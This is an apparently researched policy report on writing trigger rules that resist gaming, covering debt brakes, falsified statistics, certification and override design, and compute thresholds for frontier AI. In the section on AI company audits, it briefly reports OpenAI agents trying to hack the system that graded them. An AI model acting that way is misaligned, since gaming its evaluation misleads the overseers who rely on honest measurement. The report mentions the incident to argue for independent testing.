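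The off-budget funds are harder to defend. Poland's definition of public debt excludes borrowing by several funds at a state development bank, including those for roads and pandemic relief. At the end of 2023, public debt was about 39% of GDP by the national definition and about 50% by the EU's. The constitutional limit uses the national definition, which parliament can change by ordinary law.

Slovakia tried to make its limit more credible with a series of sanctions. Its constitutional act on fiscal responsibility, in force since 2012, originally set these bands:

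| Debt as a share of GDP | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | The finance minister explains the debt to parliament and proposes remedies |
| 53% to 55% | The government proposes measures to reduce debt, and ministers lose any pay rise from the previous year |
| 55% to 57% | The government freezes part of its spending and may not propose an increase for the next year |
| 57% to 60% | The government must propose a balanced budget |
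| 60% or more | The government must ask parliament for a vote of confidence |

Slovakia's debt thresholds have fallen by one percentage point a year since 2018 and will be 10 points lower in 2027 than in 2017. Mild early sanctions give a government time to act, but an accounting change can still move a country from one band to another. In April 2014 Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put Slovakia's 2013 debt at 55.4% of GDP, in the band that requires a spending freeze. In October, after new EU accounting standards raised measured GDP, the figure was 54.6%, just below that band.

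The harshest sanctions do not apply for 24 months after parliament approves a new government, or for longer after events such as severe recessions. A new government needs time to change its predecessor's budget, but if governments change often, the exemption can cover much of the time the rule should work. Debt rose into the top band during the pandemic, so the early sanctions did not keep it below the final threshold.

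### False figures in Greece

Poland changed what counted as debt, whereas Greece reported figures that broke the EU's accounting rules. In March 2004 Greece reported a 2003 deficit of 1.7% of GDP, but by September the figure was 4.6%. Eurostat's review found that Greece had omitted military spending and overstated the surplus of its social security funds. It also found that the deficit had been above 3% of GDP, the limit for joining the euro, in each year from 1997 to 1999.

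The Commission asked for the power to audit national accounts, but member states agreed only to weaker checks. In October 2009, a new Greek government raised the forecast for that year's deficit to 12.5% of GDP, up from 3.7% in the spring. The final figure was above 15%. In 2010 the EU gave Eurostat wider access to the records behind a country's figures, and in 2011 it introduced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting. Spain received the first fine, about €19 million, in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending.

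If Eurostat had had inspection powers in 2004, it could have checked the military and social security records before another five years of figures appeared. A law that relies on self-reported numbers should include these powers from the start, because it is difficult to get agreement on them until someone has cheated.

### Debt that deficits do not explain

Hidden borrowing often leaves a trace, because a government's debt and deficit should move together:

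change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment.

The stock-flow adjustment is the change in a government's debt minus its deficit. If a government reports a deficit of €100 billion and its debt rises by €130 billion, the adjustment is €30 billion. Many of the causes are harmless. For example, a government might borrow money and keep it in the bank, or exchange rate changes might raise the value of its foreign-currency debt.

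Payments to public companies are a common way to hide a deficit. If a government borrows €5 billion to cover a state railway's losses, the payment should add €5 billion to the deficit. If it records the payment as a purchase of shares, the debt still rises by €5 billion but the deficit does not change. Outsiders struggle to tell a genuine investment from a subsidy. In August 2024 Germany's governing coalition agreed to give the national railway an extra €4.5 billion as equity instead of grants, because equity does not count toward the debt brake.

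Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for signs that 15 EU countries used stock-flow adjustments to hide borrowing between 1980 and 2003. If they did, larger adjustments should go with smaller reported deficits; otherwise, the two should have no consistent relationship. The correlation was −0.03 before 1998 and −0.53 from 1998, when the EU's 3% deficit limit became binding.

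The study then controlled for lasting differences between countries and for the previous year's change in debt. After 1998, each additional percentage point of adjustment went with a reported deficit that was 0.25 points lower. The figure was 0.62 points for governments whose debt was on course to rise by more than 3% of GDP, and who would probably have broken the limit if they had reported their deficits honestly. The study found no clear effect for other governments with deficits. The link was especially strong for the part of the deficit due to the business cycle, as one would expect if governments hide more when real cuts would hurt most.

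The 0.62 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.19, and the period after 1998 covers only six years. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the general effect remained when von Hagen and Wolff left out various groups of countries, including Greece.

For individual countries, they added up the reported deficits since the start of the data and compared the total with actual debt.

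| Country | Debt implied by deficits, 2003 (% of GDP) | Actual debt, 2003 (% of GDP) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | −19 | 45 | 64 |
| Greece | 58 | 101 | 43 |
| Germany | 49 | 64 | 15 |
| Italy | 99 | 106 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 40 | 1 |

Finland has the largest difference because it ran surpluses and bought assets with them instead of repaying debt, not because it hid deficits. A large difference is therefore a reason to investigate, but only the details can prove deception.

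Some of Germany's difference dates from 1995, when the federal government took on the debts of the agency that had held East German state companies. The national statistics office wanted to count these debts, more than 6% of GDP, as part of the deficit. The finance minister objected, and Eurostat sided with the minister.

### Whether the rules still restrained borrowing

Defenders of debt brakes accept that some gaming happens but argue that governments would have borrowed more without the rules. The European study gives this argument some support. Von Hagen and Wolff estimate that, excluding stock-flow adjustments, debt rose by roughly 4.5% of GDP a year before 1998 and by almost three percentage points less afterward. Lower interest rates also slowed the growth of debt in those years, so the rules do not explain the whole difference.

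Compliance alone is weak evidence that a borrowing limit restrains a government, because the government may not have wanted to borrow more. For several years, Germany borrowed less than its debt brake allowed because its finance minister wanted a fully balanced budget, according to the IMK, a research institute close to the trade unions (IMK 2016).

The Swiss evidence is stronger because researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The Swiss government's *The debt brake* reports that federal debt fell by about 27 billion francs between 2003 and 2019. *The Swiss debt brake after one decade* (Paetz) attributes the improvement mainly to favorable outside conditions, and the Federal Council agrees that economic growth and immigration helped. *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt* (Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid, 2020) used the synthetic control method, which combines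 other countries into a stand-in for a Switzerland without the rule. It found that the rule lowered the ratio of public debt to GDP by an average of 2.5 percentage points up to 2010, with no evidence that the federal government had achieved this by shifting debt to lower levels of government or cutting investment.

Paetz reports that the federal debt ratio fell about nine points from 2003 to 2013. The two figures cover different periods, but together they suggest that the rule had an effect and that other factors caused much of the decline.

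Most Swiss cantons have debt brakes too. *Effects of Fiscal Rules* (2016) examines 85 years of them and finds that they reduced deficits without much evasion. The effect was stronger when the part of the budget studied closely matched the part the rule covered, as one would expect if a rule mostly restrains the spending it counts.

Even the Swiss federal rule has gaps. Government loans to a railway fund didn't count toward the ceiling, and in 2013 the government expected them to reach as much as 8 billion francs. It had already postponed the repayment date several times. The Federal Council considered repayment secure but advised against letting new funds borrow. Public support for restraint was also unusually strong in Switzerland, where 85% of voters had approved the rule. A government whose voters dislike a limit will look harder for ways around it, so the same rule may not work as well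 in other countries.

### Writing a rule that is harder to get around

The rule should cover every body whose debts the government would have to pay, including special funds and loss-making public companies. Otherwise officials can move spending to a body it doesn't cover. The definition of debt should also come from a source the government does not control. Poland's off-budget funds would have counted toward its constitutional debt limit if the limit had used the EU's definition.

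Broad coverage will not catch everything, so the rule should also compare two measures that ought to agree. For debt, these are the annual deficit and the change in debt over the year. The statistics office can publish the difference between them, called the stock-flow adjustment, each year with an itemized explanation, and any part it cannot explain can count as deficit. A limit on the whole adjustment would be too strict, because the adjustment averaged 1.56% of GDP a year in the EU from 1981 to 2003 and much of that was legitimate.

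The same method works for jobs. Suppose a law requires a government to expand support for workers when unemployment reaches 10%. A country has 100 million people of working age, of whom 72 million have jobs and 8 million are unemployed, so the rate is 8/80, or 10%. The government then enrolls 1 million unemployed people in short courses and classes them as students. The rate falls to 7/79, or 8.9%, although nobody has found work. The share of working-age people with jobs is still 72%, which exposes the change. A clause could read:

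> A person who moves from unemployment to a publicly funded course counts as unemployed for the purposes of this Act until they find work or 12 months have passed. If the unemployment rate falls below the threshold but the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs has not risen, support continues until the statistics office publishes an explanation of the difference.

The age range keeps retirements from distorting the comparison. The office needs enough independence to publish an unwelcome explanation. The choice of who certifies the result can also decide whether a trigger survives, as happened with a US law on automatic spending cuts.

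A running account reduces the reward for optimistic forecasts. Under the Swiss account, a government that overstates revenue by 2 billion to avoid cuts this year must take the 2 billion out of later budgets. This deters governments less when an election comes before the repayment, so the account should require some repayment the following year unless the economy is in recession. The account also works only if someone eventually measures the true result. Estimates of some indicators, such as the output gap, can remain uncertain for years, so for these the rule should set a date after which officials make no further corrections.

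Every debt brake needs some exemptions, because a government that cannot respond to a pandemic will abandon the rule. Each exemption should have a stated purpose, a cap, a fixed end date and a repayment requirement. The Swiss emergency clause has no fixed cap, but its separate account kept the pandemic shortfall visible when parliament moved the repayment deadline. Germany's defense exemption has neither a cap nor an end date. That may be right for a lasting military threat, but a new permanent limit that includes defense would then make more sense, because the government would still have to choose between defense and other borrowing.

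## Deciding who measures, who certifies and who may override

Cross-checks and running accounts help only if the people who apply them have no stake in the result. A trigger involves four jobs: producing the number, certifying that it meets the condition, carrying out the consequence and, where the law allows, suspending it. In Extended Benefits, the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the unemployment rate, the Secretary of Labor certifies that a state has met the test, and the state pays the benefits.

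Some combinations of these jobs are dangerous. A government that produces a number and also makes payments based on it can save money by changing the number. An official who certifies and may also suspend the policy can stop it without giving a reason, by leaving a form unsigned. Combining measurement with certification does less harm, provided certifying only means comparing a published figure with a threshold.

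### Argentina's inflation index

Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, comes under the economy ministry, as the English Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) notes. Annual inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. Officials tried to find out which shops the agency sampled, according to Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*. Then, in January 2007, the finance minister replaced the head of the price index office with one of her own former advisers. Staff went on strike in March, and the government dismissed between 13 and 19 of them that year, depending on who was counting, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week — or did they?*

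The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012) reports that Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index until the government forced her out, says a senior trade official wanted her to drop decimals instead of rounding them. Dropping the decimal turns monthly inflation of 1.9% into 1%, which lowers the annualised rate from 25.3% to 12.7%. INDEC also removed products from the basket when their prices jumped, and its director argued that poor people stop buying such things anyway. This looked more like normal practice because proper indexes do allow for shoppers who switch products, so outsiders could not easily prove that INDEC had gone too far.

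The best evidence came from prices collected outside the government. From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, used software each day to record every price on the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries. He built indexes from these prices, using official category weights where possible, and compared the indexes with official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Chile, online inflation averaged 3.00% a year and official inflation 3.19%. The averages were also close in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina.

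| Argentina | Official figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual supermarket inflation, October 2007 to March 2011 | 8.38% | 20.14% |
| Rise in the cost of a basic food basket by March 2011 | 31% | 91% |
| Share of people in poverty, 2011 | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Rise in consumer prices, start of 2007 to early 2012 | 44% | 137% |

The first three rows come from Cavallo. For the last row, The Economist compared INDEC's figure with one from PriceStats, a company that publishes inflation rates for 19 countries.

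Cavallo tested several innocent explanations. Inflation was also much higher than the official rate at a second supermarket with richer customers and in an index of only price-controlled goods. The official rate rose and fell with the online rate but was about a third as high, so he suspected that someone altered the total after staff had calculated it. The Economist's account suggests tampering at earlier stages too. A law can make both kinds of tampering harder by requiring the agency to publish its item-level prices, without the shops' names, so that outsiders can recalculate the total.

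Independent estimates made inside the country were also vulnerable. In February 2011 the government threatened several economists with large fines and jail if they kept publishing their own figures. GlobalCapital's *Wrong number* reports that one consultancy stopped the next month, citing "unjust persecution." Cavallo collected his prices remotely, where officials could not interfere. A trigger's backup indicator should have the same protection.

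*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that Argentine households used the official inflation figures but allowed for possible bias in them. A trigger can't make that allowance. Official annual inflation stayed below 9.7% throughout 2007, so a policy set to start at 10% would not have started that year, although surveys put expected inflation at 30% by the end of the year.

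The government gained as a debtor. Indexed debt made up about 42% of the total in 2007, and each extra point of inflation added more than $400 million to the cost of servicing it. Official inflation was then 8.6% and private estimates were 15–20%, so the gap was worth roughly $2.6 billion to $4.6 billion. MercoPress' *Official unconvincing Argentine July inflation* (2007) reports that Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then a presidential candidate, pointed out the link herself in a talk to Spanish businessmen that year. Holders of indexed bonds lost out. By early 2012, an amount that had followed the official index since the start of 2007 was worth about 39% less than one that had kept up with prices as measured by PriceStats.

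Cavallo doubts that these savings were the motive, because they were negligible next to the damage. He thinks officials first meant to hide what they took for a temporary rise in inflation and then could not admit they had hidden it. Understating inflation also overstates real growth, which could trigger payments on Argentina's GDP-linked securities and offset some of the savings. A drafter does not have to settle the motive to see the problem, which is that the government owed money on the index and could replace the people who calculated it.

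The IMF (2013) censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data only in February 2013, six years after the takeover, and set a deadline of September 29 for correcting them. In December the IMF noted that Argentina had still not adopted the corrective measures. According to Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*, the censure was unprecedented and could have led to the loss of voting rights or even membership. But it did nothing for investors whom Argentina had already underpaid. Cavallo and colleagues date the manipulation from 2007 to 2015, which means it continued after the censure.

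A milder dispute followed in 2026. INDEC had scheduled an index using a new method for February 10. On February 2 its director resigned, and the economy minister postponed the new index until the country had achieved "disinflation," according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). The Buenos Aires Times reported that the government denied interfering. A minister who chooses when a new method begins can choose which figure a trigger will use, even without falsifying any prices. The agency should set that date and announce it well in advance.

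### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a report showed weak job growth in July and very large downward revisions to May and June. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. The bureau revises every month's job count as more employers reply to its survey, so a large revision is not in itself a sign of misconduct.

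Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal. That is fairly good evidence that its staff still publish unwelcome numbers, and Mutikani reports no evidence of manipulation. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change in data or methods and that the public would hear about it beforehand.

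The bureau's capacity is a bigger problem than its honesty. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. It has cut the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, Heckman (2026) reports that experts warn the lost expertise will take time to replace. The administration disbanded the boards that advised the bureau on its methods and plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that these will include statisticians.

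A law that relies on the bureau's figures can protect them in two ways. It can list the grounds for dismissing the commissioner and state that revising a figure is not one of them. It can also set aside money for the series that the trigger uses, because even a government that leaves the commissioner alone can make the figure less reliable by shrinking the survey.

### Why the Comptroller General could not certify budget cuts

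In 1985 Congress gave the certifying job to an official who was too close to Congress. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set a maximum federal deficit for each fiscal year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the last. If the expected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, spending cuts would close the gap, half of them in defense. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes the procedure:

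1. The President's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts program by program, then submitted a joint report.
2. The Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit office, reviewed the report and sent the President a final version.
3. The President had to order the cuts that the Comptroller General specified.
4. Congress had a limited time to pass savings of its own. Otherwise the order took effect.

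As written, the act separated the jobs well. Two offices answering to different branches of government measured the deficit, and a third official settled their differences. But Representative Mike Synar sued within hours of the signing, and a federal employees' union sued because the act had suspended cost-of-living increases for its members.

The court ruled seven to two against the Comptroller General's role. The Comptroller General had to exercise judgment about the estimates and made the final decision on the cuts, which amounted to executing the law. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes such as "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty," terms broad enough to cover almost any disagreement. The court reasoned that because Congress may not execute laws itself, it may not give that power to someone it can dismiss. The court based its decision on who held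 the power of removal, although defenders argued that the Comptroller General was independent in practice.

The lower court had also found that Congress could hand over this much budget power, because the act's definitions and standards gave officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. This is the usual American test for such delegations.

Congress had written a fallback rule in case it lost in court. The two budget offices' report would go to a special joint committee, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. The cuts would take effect only if both houses passed the resolution and the President signed it. Congress used this procedure in July 1986 to confirm that year's cuts, but a trigger that needs a new vote is no longer automatic. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act of 1987 moved the zero-deficit target from 1991 to 1993 and made the cuts automatic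 again by giving the final decision to the director of the President's budget office. This solved the constitutional problem, but the director worked for the President and could avoid cuts with an optimistic forecast.

### What a legislature can hand over

An agency can safely apply a trigger when the law sets both the metric and the threshold, because the agency then has little to decide. It needs more guidance if it can also change the threshold, as the European Commission can with the EU's compute threshold. The law granting such a power should state its purpose, list the factors to consider and limit how far the agency may move the threshold at once.

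American law limits who may control the agency in ways that go beyond the rule in *Bowsher*. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down a provision that protected an agency's sole director from dismissal by the President. A US drafter therefore can't assume that courts would uphold a protected term for a single certifier, and should rely more on published data and narrow questions than on that protection.

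A law that relies on a private index can adopt the index's method as it stood on a particular date, which is safe, but the method goes out of date. If the law adopts the method "as amended from time to time," the private publisher can change the law's effect. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law under which large coal producers helped to set wages and hours for their competitors. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a communications subsidy for which a private company calculates key figures, because the federal regulator keeps control. The safest arrangement is for the private body to calculate the result and a public body to adopt it. Similarly, AI companies may have to report a number but should not certify whether it triggers a rule against them.

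### Four kinds of override

| Design | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Modest, reversible consequences, such as extra weeks of benefits | A faulty number has its full effect until the legislature changes the law |
| A suspension that lapses unless the legislature confirms it | Costly consequences, if the legislature can meet quickly | A government with a secure majority will usually get its way |
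| A published reason and a time limit | Cases where officials may have evidence that the indicator leaves out | Officials can renew the suspension again and again unless the law forbids it |
| A supermajority vote | Rules that restrain the legislature itself | A minority can block a justified suspension |

A supermajority requirement is weaker than it looks unless it is in a constitution, because a simple majority can usually repeal an ordinary law. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had a provision worth copying, which let Congress avoid the automatic cuts by passing other savings. Such a provision lets politicians pursue the same aim by a different method.

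For most triggers, a combination of a published reason and legislative confirmation works well:

> The Secretary may suspend the consequence for 30 days by publishing the reasons, the evidence and the latest value of the indicator. The suspension then ends unless the legislature has extended it by law. The Secretary may not suspend the same consequence again for 12 months.

If the trigger restricts something dangerous, 30 days without the restriction may be too long. The law can then let an official tighten it alone but require confirmation to loosen it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed discretion that mostly allows tightening. Under his proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could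 extend the wait substantially. Companies could fairly object that such a power only ever grows, so each extension should have an end date.

### A minister or an independent certifier

Supporters of ministerial discretion point out that voters can remove a minister, and that a minister can consider facts the number doesn't capture. Someone with discretion could have stopped a payment tied to the Sahm rule when the rule was triggered in 2024. But the minister often belongs to the government that must pay or give something up, and so has a reason to dispute the number.

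An independent certifier whose decisions people can challenge in court removes much of that conflict, but courts are slow. Argentina's dispute over the 2013 payment on its GDP-linked securities reached the Court of Appeal only in 2024. The investors also argued that Argentina had determined its GDP in bad faith, but the trial judge did not have to decide that claim because the contract's wording settled the case. Courts can answer a narrow question, such as whether a published figure reached 6.5%, much more easily than they can judge an agency's motives.

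The certifier should have almost no discretion, and the minister's should be limited to suspension, with a published reason and a deadline. The law should also require that benefits continue during a lawsuit and that a company under a costly restriction get a ruling within weeks.

This division is harder to maintain when deciding whether the condition is met requires judgment. Amodei wants governments to be able to block an AI model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public," under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgment calls. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

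### Numbers that AI companies hold

An AI company that applies its own safety threshold usually runs the tests, decides whether the results cross the threshold, applies the safeguards and can change the policy. Publishing more does not fully solve the problem of one company doing all four jobs. Amodei has conceded of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

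Outside review helps somewhat. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluation group METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is much more than the public gets, but a reviewer who works from documents and answers may not know what else to ask for.

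Evaluators who work inside the company could see more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access that *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes as permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says they would have access like an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. It compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

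In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring all frontier AI companies to have embedded evaluators. The law would also require companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would require testing by government agencies or by outside organizations that those agencies license. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A White House accord calls for similar steps on evaluators across the industry.

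Legal backing matters most when evaluators find a problem, because a company that invited them in voluntarily can ask them to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. A law should therefore let only the regulator end an evaluator's access, fund evaluators through an industry levy instead of fees from the company they examine, and let them report directly to the certifying body. It should also require that evaluators be rotated, since people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook.

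Evaluators also need audit rights, meaning legal access to original records, so that they can measure the same thing in a second way. Suppose a company reports that a training run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Its records show 50,000 chips running for 60 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the total was

50,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶,

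which is over the threshold. The company's figure would be right if the chips ran at about 31% of full speed, so the auditor should ask for the usage logs. For tests of a model's abilities, at least one measurement should run on computers that the model cannot reach. In an incident this year that Amodei describes, a group of OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the system that graded their performance.

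Penalties for false reports have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If crossing a threshold would cost a company $50 million and audits catch one false report in five, a fine deters cheating only if it exceeds $50 million / 0.2, or $250 million. If audits catch half of all false reports, the fine only has to exceed $100 million, so better inspection allows smaller penalties. Fines need not be the only cost of a false report. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm.

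The law should punish false figures and leave honest revisions alone, since a company that pays a fine for every correction will stop making them. A clause could read:

> A company that corrects its own figure within 60 days owes no penalty, but the corrected figure applies from the date of the correction. If a company knowingly reports a false figure or withholds the records needed to check one, the certifying body shall treat the threshold as crossed until an auditor establishes the true value.

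## Writing a compute threshold that firms cannot easily stay under

An audit can catch a false compute figure, but a company can also report honestly and stay below a threshold if the law doesn't count some of the work that makes its model capable. The legal definition of training compute therefore matters as much as the level of the threshold.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure:

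- The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends.
- The developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are no argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.
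- The Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can also move the line itself.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has no rebuttal procedure. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. A revenue test exempts universities and small firms, but also a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has no sales yet.

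California must review its definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires officials to consider whether a company can know before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An analysis by the California Assembly explains that an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but the final version only provides for recommendations. Changing the threshold therefore requires the legislature to act.

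### Estimating training compute

Companies can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the chips and how long they ran, as in the audit example above. The other starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works backward to correct it.

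The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations using the 37 billion, which is below the EU line, and about 6.0 × 10²⁵ using all 671 billion, which is well above it. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no operations, but a law that quotes the formula should specify which parameters to count.

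A law should also say whether all operations count equally. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and a company might argue that low-precision operations should count for less. The Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its precision.

### One model with several totals

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens:

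6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A company might train a model with 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 4% below the EU line of 10²⁵, and then use another 5%, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations, on further work. If the extra work counts, the total is 1.008 × 10²⁵ and the model is over the line. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether it counts depends on what the company did.

| Use of the extra operations | Treatment in the guidelines | Total |
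|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Counts | 1.008 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating private training data | Counts | 1.008 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | Need not count | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | Need not count | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Safety tests | Need not count | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
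| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |

Leaving out safety tests is sensible, since counting them would give companies a reason to test less. Exempting the scoring model is harder to justify, because its scores directly shape what the main model learns.

Whether discarded data counts can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 4.8 × 10²³ operations produce about 600 billion tokens. If the company kept the best tenth for training and counted only those tokens, its total would be about 9.65 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission requires the company to count all the tokens, because it could not have selected the best tenth without generating the rest.

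A larger omission concerns distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a second, usually larger, model. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the second model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the ability of a model far above the threshold while its own total stays below it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

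Estimates also have errors. The Commission accepts a margin of 30%, so the true figure behind an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ could be anywhere between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵. For any estimate from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵, an honest company cannot be sure whether the true figure exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵. Given the earlier comparison of false alarms and misses, the law should favor notification in these cases, because a notice is a small burden. It could require one whenever the upper end of the estimate's error range exceeds 10²⁵.

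Rounding causes a smaller problem. The Commission asks for estimates with two significant figures, so 1.008 × 10²⁵ becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is not greater than 10²⁵. The unrounded number is presumably the one that counts, but the Extended Benefits look-back shows why a law should specify the arithmetic.

Finally, the result can depend on when the training happens. Suppose the company does the extra training six months after releasing the model. The AI Act's preamble refers to work done "prior to deployment," which would leave the total at 9.6 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, later work by the same developer is part of the same model, even after release, and the company is expected to keep counting. The guidelines' reading is the better one to write into the law, because otherwise a company could release a model early and finish training it afterward.

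### How the line goes out of date

Forecasters expect a fixed compute threshold to cover a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate with 90% intervals that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶. They also expect the number of models added each year to rise. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

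In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow counting rule does not explain the low totals. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

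If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but it must publish a report at deployment only for models above the compute threshold. Some of the year's most capable models would not require one.

The disclosure also makes the forecasts less reliable, because they rely partly on public estimates of compute. If every estimate were twice the true figure, only models with estimates above 2 × 10²⁶ would actually exceed 10²⁶. Nobody can make that correction yet, because Kaplan's statement covers one company and gives no exact totals.

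Growth in training runs and improvements in training methods call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ to keep pace with the largest runs. To catch models with the same abilities as before, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a factor of 144 below the first figure.

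Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on why the law has one, as it did with the reservoir and the employment program. It should rise if the aim is to supervise the few companies at the frontier. If some level of ability is dangerous whoever reaches it, the threshold should fall, and the law will cover many more companies.

### Compute as a first filter

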